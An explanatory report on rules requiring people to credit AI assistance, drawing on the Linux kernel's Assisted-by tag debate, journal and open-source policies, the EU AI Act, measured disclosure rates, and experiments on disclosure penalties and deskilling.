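# How Rules for Crediting AI Assistance Affect Effort, Skill, Responsibility and Error Detection

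## What crediting an AI tool means and what it is supposed to achieve

An attribution rule, also called a credit-the-tool norm, is a norm or requirement that people state when, and sometimes how, AI contributed to their work. Scientific journals, software projects, employers and lawmakers have begun to write such rules. IACIS's *AI Use Policy*, for instance, requires authors in the journal *Issues in Information Systems* to acknowledge any use of generative AI within the article itself. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies on AI contributions to open source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and found that 48.8% oblige contributors to disclose AI use. Most of the rules in software are very new. Of the 92 stand-alone policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked over time, projects created 8 in 2025 and the other 84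 in 2026.

### One patch and the terms it needs

In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system kernel, submitted ten patches, or proposed code changes, to address an old slowdown in the kernel that appears when many processors read the same file at once. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays his account that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks himself and measured a 23-fold improvement on a synthetic test, though he expected real workloads to gain far less. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations run in a particular order. Torvalds handed further development to another programmer.

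If the patches had carried a line reading "Assisted-by", followed by the tool's name, that line would have been an *AI label*, a mark showing readers that someone used AI. The paragraph above is closer to an *assistance record*, a fuller account of what the AI did, what the person did and who checked the result. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) makes much the same distinction in its study of 203 student software repositories. It separates students who only named an AI tool in the project's description from those who credited the tool with a particular piece of work, such as the code for a motor.

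A *disclosure penalty* is the drop in rating, trust or pay that a person receives for the same work once others know AI was used. For example, reviewers might think less of a patch, or of its author, if the patch is labeled as AI-assisted than if the same code had no label.

The reviewers who found the race condition were acting as *overseers*, people charged with checking AI output or behaviour and able to correct or stop it. So was Torvalds while he directed the assistant. Overseers who lean on an automated aid are prone to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not report it: an assistant reviews some code, raises no alarm about a race, and its user looks no further. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence. An assistant advises removing a safeguard, a test fails, and the user removes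 the safeguard anyway. (Both examples are invented; nothing suggests that Torvalds did either.)

A *responsibility judgement* is an opinion about who deserves blame or praise for an outcome. An observer who reads about the race makes one by deciding that Torvalds, Anthropic or nobody deserves the blame. Users also make such judgements about themselves. *Accountability* has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It is the expectation of having to explain one's work to someone who can reward or sanction it, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. For example, a programmer who posts code to a public mailing list can expect questions about it, whatever readers later conclude about blame.

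### Record, praise, authorship and responsibility

Crediting Claude Code with the patches could mean noting that Torvalds used it, praising it for the speed-up, naming it as a legal author, or holding it responsible for the race condition. It is easy to do one of these without the others, and a rule written for one may have no effect on the rest.

A record of AI use is a factual statement, but people readily treat it as a way of assigning praise. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to note a tool that found a bug, partly because this "gives credit where it is due" and partly because other developers may want to try the tool. Critics see the same note as free advertising for the company that sells the tool. Disclosure also raises the question of how much praise the person deserves. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity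 of AI Disclosure?* (2026) quotes a participant who felt bound to disclose because the AI had done so much of the work that they could not "pass off the work as my own". Another saw no need because they had used the AI only as a reference. The question was, in effect, about a fact, but both participants answered it by weighing how much of the praise was theirs. People who understand "credit" in this way will leave out uses they consider minor, including some that a reviewer would want to know about.

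Legal authorship has separate rules. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes guidance from the US Copyright Office under which people who create a work with AI may claim copyright in their own contributions, and should describe the AI material separately when they register the work. A good record helps with such a claim, but labelling the tool does not make it a legal author. LPAR also predicts that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. This is the blogger's inference, and the post concedes that case law is unsettled. Software projects also ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to sign this certificate, on the ground that only humans can legally do so, and makes the signer fully responsible for the contribution.

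Contributors can be held responsible for their work even when no record shows that they used AI. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of policies hold the human contributor responsible for what they submit, and that no policy releases them from responsibility. The Python library Requests allows contributors to use AI, but they must delete any tag naming it as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". The Linux kernel dropped its required AI label in October 2026 but kept the human signature.

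Responsibility can also remain unsettled when AI use is fully disclosed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a scientific reviewer who submits model-generated objections without being able to evaluate or defend them. Full disclosure would show where the objections came from, but it would not settle whether the delegation was legitimate, whether the reviewer should lose professional credit, or who must put things right if a sound paper is rejected. This is a position paper that argues from two illustrative cases, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

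### Four hopes, two routes

People who favour attribution rules hope they will encourage effort, among other things. Hora and colleagues describe open source review as an exchange in which a reviewer, often a volunteer, gives scarce attention and expects the contributor's own work in return. AI makes it easy for contributors to skip their half. Therefore, 67.3% of the policies demand a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. An attribution rule might support that demand if people who have to state what the AI did also want to have done some of the work themselves.

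A longer-term hope is that people who keep doing part of the work, and who must be able to describe the rest, will keep the skills it requires. Of the rules' aims, this is the one they regulate least directly. Hora and colleagues classify policies by six aspects, including disclosure, responsibility and human involvement, but none of the six covers whether contributors gain or lose ability over time. A programmer can thoroughly understand a patch today and still be less able to write one alone next year.

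Crediting rules are also meant to keep someone answerable for the work. When a race condition surfaces, a named person should be available to explain and repair the code. Mastodon, a social networking project, makes the human contributor "the sole party responsible" for a contribution.

The last hope is that readers will know what to check, and projects state it more plainly than the others. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) identifies helping reviewers verify AI-generated content as the key rationale for disclosure in contribution guidelines. How much a bare label helps is disputed. The kernel developer Christian Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the label to a generic "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), since even that would prompt careful review. David Hildenbrand (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Remove the requirement for LLM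 attribution*, granted that a tag helps a little but complained that it leaves him "clueless" about how the contributor used the AI.

A crediting rule can serve these goals in two ways. People can change how they work because they expect the label, and readers can change how they judge or check the work when they see the label.

Effects on effort and skill depend on authors anticipating the rule while they work, because they have finished by the time a reader sees the label. Better checking depends on how readers respond to the label. Keeping someone answerable draws on both, since an author may prepare for questions and readers may then ask them. Rule-writers can check whether authors know about the rule and whether readers notice the label, since neither group can respond otherwise. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that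 many kernel contributors were unaware of the labelling requirement.

Anticipation can also change behavior in ways the rule's supporters don't want. An author who expects a label might check the code twice, but might instead hide the AI use, or decide that nobody will believe in their contribution and leave all the work to the AI. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* found this last response among people who made pictures with an image generator, most of whom withdrew from the creative process when they anticipated disclosure. The routes also affect each other, because an author who suffers a disclosure penalty will remember it when next deciding what to do and what to admit.

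### Unaided skill and assisted performance

*Unaided skill* is how well a person performs without the AI, and *assisted performance* is how well the person and the AI perform together. One can rise while the other falls, so an organisation that measures only assisted performance will not notice a change in unaided skill.

A hypothetical reviewer checks 100 faulty patches. Working alone, she would find the fault in 60 of them, while her AI tool finds it in 80. If the 20 faults the tool misses are no harder for her than the rest, and she looks for them as carefully as she would without the tool, she catches 60% of them, or 12, and together they catch 92.

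Two years later she has come to rely on the tool and would find only 30 of 100 faults alone. The tool has improved and finds 90. She now catches 3 of the 10 it misses, so together they catch 93.

| | Reviewer alone | Tool alone | Tool's misses that she catches | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 12 of 20 | 92 |
| Two years later | 30 | 90 | 3 of 10 | 93 |

Assisted performance has risen by one point while unaided skill has halved. Had she kept her skill, the pair would now catch 96. The loss would be obvious when the tool was unavailable or could not detect a type of fault, because she would then catch only 30. Her decline from 60 to 30 is *deskilling*, the loss of unaided skill, or failure to acquire it, through reliance on a tool. A trainee who started with the tool and never got past 30 would also count, though no one could point to a decline. Deskilling studies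 would have to test whether people really lose skill in this way; the figures here only show how a good team score could conceal it.

### What each kind of study can show

People arguing about attribution rules cite very different kinds of experiments. Label experiments hold the work constant and vary what readers learn about it. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people each read the same human-written news article. Some saw a statement that AI tools had assisted with it, and the pictured author's race and gender also varied. Participants then rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely they were to share it. Those who saw the statement gave lower ratings, by less than 0.15 of a point on a seven-point scale. Because the text never changed, the statement must have caused the drop, but the experiment cannot show how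 authors behave when they expect a label. It also measured opinions of the article, not errors found in it, and a reader can rate a text lower without noticing any of its mistakes. Even in this controlled setting, only 78.8% of participants correctly recalled whether there had been an AI statement.

Experiments on anticipated disclosure, such as *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, test the earlier route directly because they vary what the *author* expects. Participants in that study made images, where much of the value comes from an audience recognising a human creator. A programmer fixing a file-reading bug depends less on that recognition and might react differently.

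In accountability experiments, researchers tell some participants, but not others, that they will have to justify their decisions. A good result in these experiments supports an attribution rule only to the extent that the rule leads someone to ask for a justification. A label that no one follows up on creates very little accountability in this sense.

Studies that examine only AI use don't test the effects of labels or crediting rules. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists and laypeople using the same image generator. The artists produced more accurate copies and more divergent ideas, which suggests that existing expertise improves performance with AI. But the groups differed before the study began, and each person completed only eight trials, so the study provides no evidence on whether regular use reduces skill. Even a study that found such a loss would not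 have tested whether disclosing AI use remedies it.

Field evidence has the advantage of coming from real projects, but policy surveys describe what projects require, not what contributors do. Counts of labelled work are also hard to interpret. If the share of patches with an AI label falls from 20% to 10%, we can't tell from the count alone whether contributors are using AI less or admitting it less.

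## Writing the rule: what to record, in what detail and for whom

Anyone drafting an attribution rule must decide which uses of AI it covers, how much detail it requires, who sees the statement, who signs for the work, and what happens when people ignore the rule. The Linux kernel developers answered most of these questions in writing, debated their answers in public and changed some of them within a year, so their rule is a good first example.

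### The Linux kernel's rule

The policy came out of the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of the developers who decide which code enters each part of the kernel. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written position. The maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that they did not want purely machine-generated submissions, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The document shipped with Linux 7.0.

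The firmest provision on AI in the Linux kernel documentation is that only humans may sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, which certifies their right to submit the code. They sign it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to the patch. The signer must also review all AI-generated code and make sure it complies with the licensing requirements. The certificate covers only the code's origin, so a contributor could sign it truthfully without understanding the patch. The duty to review fills that gap, at least formally.

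The policy also asked for a tag in a fixed format:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The agent name is the AI tool, and the model version is the specific model behind it. The optional entries are for specialised analysis programs such as Coccinelle and Sparse, which search code for known kinds of fault. Compilers, editors and other basic tools are not listed. The documentation gives the example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`.

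The tag's stated purpose was to track how AI's role in kernel development changes. It is an AI label that includes a product name. A contributor who has carefully reviewed every line of the code would write the same tag as one who has read none of it.

### What use triggers the rule

The Linux kernel's document on coding assistants asks for the tag when AI tools "contribute", but doesn't say how much they must contribute. The guidelines on a companion page apply when a tool, rather than someone who signed off the patch, created a "meaningful amount of content". They exempt trivial tweaks to existing content and help with menial tasks.

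In July 2026, the kernel developer Boris Burkov showed how much this leaves open by listing seven ways of using a language model on a patch and asking which of them called for the tag. He had been tagging patches that a model wrote, whether or not he had reviewed every line. He had not been tagging patches where a model helped him explore designs, debug a problem or review code he had written himself, because he thought that would put the tag on nearly every patch and make it meaningless. The last item on his list was learning something useful from the AI summary above Google results, which he hoped most people would agree needed no tag. Yet the companion guidelines' request to note any tool that found a bug nearly covers the debugging help he left untagged, so a conscientious developer could read both documents and still not know what to disclose.

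A rule that covers any use of AI is easy to state, but it runs into Burkov's problem. The problem is acute for the Linux kernel because the project itself now uses AI to check contributions. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and reports that developers run several leading models on each patch. If AI review counted as assistance, every patch would need a label.

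One way to choose a threshold is to find out what readers want to know. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* reports a vignette study from August 2025 in which 727 US adults each read a short description of a hypothetical case of somebody writing with AI where no rule forbade it. Some participants imagined being the writer and others a reader. The descriptions varied in whether the writer could have produced something comparable alone, how much effort the writer made, how closely the writer steered the AI, and how much of the AI's text went directly into the final version. Participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. None of them faced a mandatory rule or saw an AI label, so the results concern opinions rather than behaviour.

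Readers wanted disclosure more than writers did. The researchers report that the odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If 80% of readers said yes, odds of 4 to 1, then about 45% of writers would.) In their statistical model, however, the gap depends on how the writer used the AI. The 79.7% figure applies to a writer who could not have managed alone, made little effort, steered the AI little and copied little from it. If that writer had steered the AI closely, the model's estimates imply almost no gap.

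When a writer had directed the AI towards a definite goal, readers saw much less need for disclosure, with the odds of saying it was needed about 71% lower, while writers saw slightly more need. Writers who let the AI take the lead therefore felt less obliged to say so, even though readers most wanted to be told in those cases. A rule that asks contributors to disclose whatever they consider significant will probably miss some of the cases readers care about.

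Direct copying multiplied readers' odds of answering yes by about 2.6, while the writer's effort made no detectable difference. This favours a trigger that contributors can observe, such as whether AI-generated code or text remains in what they submit. Hildenbrand wanted an exception for code that a developer dictates to a model in such detail that typing it would have given the same result, because he would learn no more from a tag on it than from "Assisted-by: vim" (a text editor). The readers in the vignette study would largely agree with him. But the exception depends on what the contributor could have written unaided, which a reviewer cannot check.

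### How much detail to ask for

The kernel's dispute began on 1 July 2026 with the proposal for a generic "Assisted-by: LLM" tag. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, saw this as a compromise that would end the free advertising in the project's permanent history, but he would have preferred no disclosure rule at all.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, developers could find the code it might have tainted. They could also find a model's code if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove valuable. Both require the exact model and version, so a project that wants either cannot accept the generic label. Theodore Ts'o objected that some developers work with unreleased products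 whose names are not public.

Hildenbrand argued that the degree of use mattered far more than the brand. He suggested adding a comment to the generic tag, with examples ranging from translating the commit message (the description stored with a change) through generating test cases and cleaning up logic to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev had already tried something similar. In the discussion of Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, he showed the tag `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` and said it was easy to teach the AI agent to add such notes. This saves the author work, but the author then has to check that the notes are accurate.

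Office workers also distinguish between kinds of help. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers at IBM, who imagined writing a document at a large technology company with a partner. The researchers randomly described the partner as either a colleague or an AI system, and the document as academic, professional or technical. The workers then judged how much authorship credit the partner deserved for contributions that differed in type, in size and in whether the partner had volunteered them or been asked for them. All three affected the answers, and the workers consistently gave the AI less credit than a human colleague for an equivalent contribution.

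He and colleagues conclude that disclosure needs more than a yes or a no, which is well supported as a finding about credit. The finding also suggests a problem with asking for the AI's share of the work. If workers discount what an AI does, their answers may understate that share. Asking which tasks the AI did is less exposed to this bias. People also seem to weigh effort when they assign credit but not when they decide whether AI use should be disclosed. One worker in the IBM survey thought that credit came down to the human's effort, but effort had no detectable effect on whether the vignette participants wanted disclosure. People can think that a hard-working author deserves more praise and still want to know that the author used AI.

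The same researchers helped to turn the survey into the AI Attribution Toolkit, an experimental questionnaire that produces a standard statement. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* lists its three main questions: how much work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. Users can then generate a short or long version of the statement. Users answer the first question by making the kind of comparison in which the surveyed workers gave the AI less credit. The other two answers are more useful to a reviewer, who can follow them up.

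Torvalds described how he made his patches for the file-reading slowdown, so they show what the choice of detail means in practice. The three statements below use invented wording, but their facts come from his description.

A bare label:

`Assisted-by: LLM`

The reviewer learns from this line only that a language model had some part in the patch. The same line could appear on a patch whose author wrote all the code and used a model only to translate the description. It might make a reviewer more careful, but it doesn't show which parts of the patch to check.

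A named tool:

`Assisted-by: Claude:[model version]`

Now the reviewer also knows which product and version was used. If that version later proves to have a characteristic weakness, someone can search the history for all the work it was used on. The name adds little to the current review unless the reviewer knows that model's tendencies.

An assistance record:

> Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under my direction. I ran the benchmarks myself. The 23-fold improvement is from a synthetic test, and I expect real workloads to gain far less.

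A reviewer learns much more from this version. One assistant wrote the code, wrote the tests and carried out a review, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three, and a passing test is weaker evidence than it looks. The author reports checking only the speed himself. A reviewer would have good reason to examine what happens when operations overlap, which is where reviewers of the real patches found the race condition, though they may well have found it just as quickly without a record. Even this version leaves out whether Torvalds read the code line by line. The toolkit's question about who reviewed the work would have elicited that.

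A free-text record takes longer to write than a fixed tag and is harder to count or search. A project that wants the benefits of both can ask for a short tag and a few sentences, provided it knows who will read each.

### Who sees the statement

Much of the July argument was about who the tag was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, defended it because he evaluated tagged patches differently from those that a person had made alone. He had no interest in statistics and did not mind what the tag contained. Laurent Pinchart also used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it, but he needed it only at submission. Jeff Layton, who had proposed removing the tag, thought the natural place for the information was the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches to reviewers and has room for nuance. Lorenzo Stoakes preferred a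 standard tag, which he could see at a glance and search for.

A tag in the commit message stays in the project's history permanently, and several developers saw no reason to keep it there after review. Corbet reported on 22 July that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches, and he asked whether a generic tag would be enough to stop this. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, had by then separated what reviewers are told from what the permanent history records. Pinchart told the list that the project requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids "assisted-by" lines and listing an AI as co-author.

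The kernel maintainers reached a similar position when they met in Prague on 8 October 2026. They agreed to remove the tag requirement but still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, and the suggestion was to put this in the cover letter. LPAR, which quotes the news site LWN's report of the meeting, objects that nobody will easily be able to tell later whether a defect came from AI-generated code. That matters for the purposes Corbet had listed. The mailing list keeps old cover letters, but an investigator would have to match them to the code one by one. Cover letters are therefore enough if the rule is only meant to help with current review, but tracing faults years later requires the permanent tag.

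The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to describe their use of AI both in the cover letter, for editors, and in the article, for readers. Within the article, authors should report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and any use of AI to collect or analyse data or to make figures in the methods section. This arrangement suits readers because somebody trying to judge or repeat an analysis will look in the methods and may never reach the acknowledgements.

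Individual journals do not always pass such instructions on. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) cites a review of vascular surgery journals in which 72% had an explicit policy on generative AI, but only 56% specified where authors should put the disclosure.

### Who signs for the work

All the journals in that review barred AI from authorship and held humans accountable. The ICMJE does the same because it requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version and be accountable for its accuracy or integrity. A language model can draft and revise, but it doesn't qualify as an author because it cannot be accountable.

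O'Driscoll and McGreal explain the distinction using terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The *principal* is the party whose position a text represents and who must answer for it, and the *designer* chooses the words. (Goffman called the designer the "author", but they changed the term to avoid confusion.) A politician with a speechwriter is the principal of a speech the speechwriter designed. On this account, an AI can share the designer's role, while the human who decides what to keep and stand behind remains the principal. This is why the kernel maintainers could agree to drop the tag but keep the human signature.

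The systemd project, which makes software that starts and manages services on Linux machines, relies only on the contributor's signature. Its policy, which Brauner quoted to the kernel list, treats AI like any traditional tool and forbids crediting it in any way that suggests ownership. Contributors must do the thinking and planning before they hand the "grunt work" to AI, and must be able to explain why they did things the way they did. Reviewers aren't told when a patch came from an AI, but they can always question the contributor who signed it.

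Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. For example, a newspaper that automatically publishes an AI-written report of a council meeting must disclose this, unless an editor reviews the report and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it. The separate duty to disclose deepfakes has no equivalent exception.

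This design gives publishers a reason to review AI text, especially if they fear a disclosure penalty. But Article 50 does not set a standard for how thorough the review must be. An editor can remove the label after skimming a report or after checking every figure, and readers see the same unlabelled page either way. A drafter who copies the exception should specify what the reviewer must check and require a record of the review, even if only the organisation keeps it.

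### What happens if nobody complies

A disclosure rule depends on information that usually only the contributor has. On 1 July, Corbet counted 706 changes with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He did not know how many should have had it, but he assumed that people were widely ignoring the rule and thought the project should either enforce it seriously or drop it.

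Vlastimil Babka did not believe enforcement was possible. A contributor can deny having used AI, and a maintainer can't prove otherwise, even when the signs are obvious. He thought this had probably happened already in the kernel's memory-management code. When a disclosure rule can't be enforced, the whole burden falls on the people who disclose. In July, Kroah-Hartman was not troubled that contributors might lie. He would ask those who seemed to be hiding something, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

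Other rules base their consequences on something easier to observe. At systemd, contributors who cannot show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust and may be excluded from the project. A maintainer can test that understanding by asking questions, without establishing which tool produced the code. This rule looks like the most enforceable option, although it takes up reviewers' time.

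Babka wanted to let maintainers give low priority to anything that looks to them like careless AI output. They would not need proof or an admission, but they could misjudge an honest newcomer. They would also need the project's backing. Stoakes had tried this approach and found the second-guessing that followed exhausting. Publishing platforms can also limit distribution and earnings, as Medium does for AI-generated writing whose authors do not disclose it. IBM's toolkit has no sanctions and depends on users' honesty. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but a regulator still has to find out that a text came from an AI and that nobody reviewed it.

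In the kernel, poor compliance was the decisive argument against requiring the tag. After the Prague meeting, Levin posted a patch to delete the requirement. By his count, reported by Linuxiac, about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, while developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors were deliberately leaving it out, so maintainers could not infer from a missing tag that a change was made without AI. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some people would ignore them, and Torvalds replied that he would not make rules against using particular tools.

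By 16 October several prominent maintainers had backed Levin's patch but had not yet merged it. The patch would leave the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged, and a developer in the July thread had already pointed out that these clearly ask contributors to disclose code-generation tools. Slashdot announced that maintainers could now submit AI-generated code without declaring it. That is true of the tag, but the guidelines still ask for disclosure, so a new contributor who read only the headline would get the rule wrong.

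## Why AI use goes unreported: lost credit and faulty memory

Compliance is also low outside the Linux kernel. Since 2023 the JAMA Network's medical journals have required authors to answer questions about AI use when they submit a manuscript. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that AI use was declared in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of these journals up to May 2025. The share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period, and the researchers later mentioned rates of up to 6% in a published reply, *Author AI Disclosure*. The BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found disclosures in 5.7% of 25,114 research papers submitted to 49 of the group's journals between then and November.

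Both counts come from real mandatory rules, but they don't show how many authors *should* have said yes, which is much harder to find out.

### How much use goes unreported

AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. In the published version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), the range is 28% to 76%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a researcher who once asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test counts as a user in a survey but may have used no AI on the paper they sent to the BMJ.

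In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. To estimate its false-positive rate, they also ran it on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT came out, and it flagged 40 of them (0.22%). The publisher required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did so, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025). The detector cannot distinguish text that AI generated from text that AI translated or edited, so some authors who didn't disclose may have believed that their kind of use didn't count.

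The lowest reported disclosure rate comes from He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 require disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing help, about 0.1%. For early 2025, they estimated the ratio of AI use to disclosure at roughly 40 to 1. AI use grew just as fast in journals with policies as in journals without them.

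The 0.1% probably understates disclosure, because He and Bu's full texts came mostly from open-access publishers and they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) included subscription journals in its sample and found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025. The figure was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks for a separate AI declaration in the manuscript, and 1.3% across all other publishers combined. Authors seem to disclose more often when a journal gives them a specific place to do so. The 40-to-1 ratio also needs care, because its first term is a statistical estimate of how much AI text a whole group of papers contains, not a count of individual papers.

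Disclosure is more common in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Some of the ICLR statements said the authors had not used AI, so the 64% overstates admitted use. Even so, both figures are an order of magnitude above the medical ones, which makes it hard to argue that researchers will always ignore such rules.

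### The missing-label calculation

When disclosure is rare, the absence of a label is weak evidence that someone worked without AI. Suppose a journal receives 100 submissions, 60 of them produced with AI help, and 30% of those 60 are labelled as such. Then 18 submissions have a label and 82 do not. Of those 82, 40 were produced without AI and 42 with it. An unlabelled submission therefore has a 51% chance of having been produced with AI help, compared with 60% for submissions overall.

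More generally, if *u* is the share of submissions that use AI and *d* is the share of those that disclose it, and nobody claims AI use falsely, then the chance that an unlabelled submission used AI is

*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*).

With *u* fixed at 60%, the result depends on disclosure like this:

| Share of AI users who disclose | Chance that an unlabelled submission used AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
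| 30% | 51% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 13% |

About 93% of AI users would have to disclose their use before the chance that an unlabelled submission involved AI fell to 10%. Disclosure at the BMJ journals was far below that. If half of their submissions involved AI and 5.7% of all submissions disclosed it, an unlabelled submission still had a 47% chance of involving AI.

The formula treats all AI use alike, which may understate the problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI helped to design the research or when humans had little involvement. But authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. If people who relied on AI more heavily are less likely to disclose it, the papers without disclosures will include much of the work that most needs checking, while reviewers spend their extra care on papers in which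 AI only corrected the grammar.

### The disclosure penalty

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because other people think less of them when they do. In 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that participants consistently placed less trust in a person or firm that disclosed AI use than in one that did not. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports some of the effects. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20%.

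Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they trace this loss of trust to impressions that the person is departing from the normal way of working, is less committed to the job, and is less authentic. They warn that a mandate can penalise the people who comply with it.

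*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) compared help from AI with help from humans. According to the summary in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026), observers saw employees who used AI as less competent, less motivated and less hireable than employees who relied on other people. The penalty therefore reflects not only a dislike of people who need help, but also a judgment about using AI.

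It also reaches people's pay. In the first experiment reported by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, 303 participants imagined running a small business and hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. Half of them read that the designer had asked to use an AI system and that they had agreed. This group offered $33 on average, and the other half offered $47. The standardised difference, written *d*, was −1.23, meaning that the two averages were 1.23 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.)

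That experiment doesn't isolate a penalty for identical work, because participants made their offers before the advertisement existed. They could reasonably have expected a worse advertisement or thought that each hour of work would now be easier for the designer. Other experiments in the series address this by having participants set the bonus after the work was finished or by holding its quality constant. In one, participants gave a freelancer a $15 bonus for an advertisement made with AI and $27 when nothing indicated AI use. A salaried designer also received less for using AI, $16 compared with $31. In another experiment, four years of working together did not shrink the gap. In the last two experiments, people paid real gig workers real money and still paid the AI users less.

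By March 2026 the series had grown to 13 studies with 4,956 participants, which Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Penalty*. They found that people paid less to workers who used AI because they saw less effort and less *agency* in the work, where agency means being the source of its main ideas. Workers who kept creative control of the core tasks recovered most of the lost pay, and contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty.

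An employer could use both findings by requiring assistance records that show which decisions the person made, instead of bare labels, and by forbidding managers from using those records to set pay. None of these experiments tested that combination.

The penalty is sometimes small. In an experiment by Cheong and colleagues, news readers rated an article only slightly lower when it carried a statement disclosing AI use. They had just read the article, while many of Schilke and Reimann's participants knew little about the person they were judging except that the person had used AI.

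### Code review, where the results conflict

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 software engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code. They were told that another engineer had written it, either with or without AI. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

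Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) give more detail about that study in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. It took place at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. The overall effect was *d* = −0.31, but it was −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and practically zero (−0.02) among those who had.

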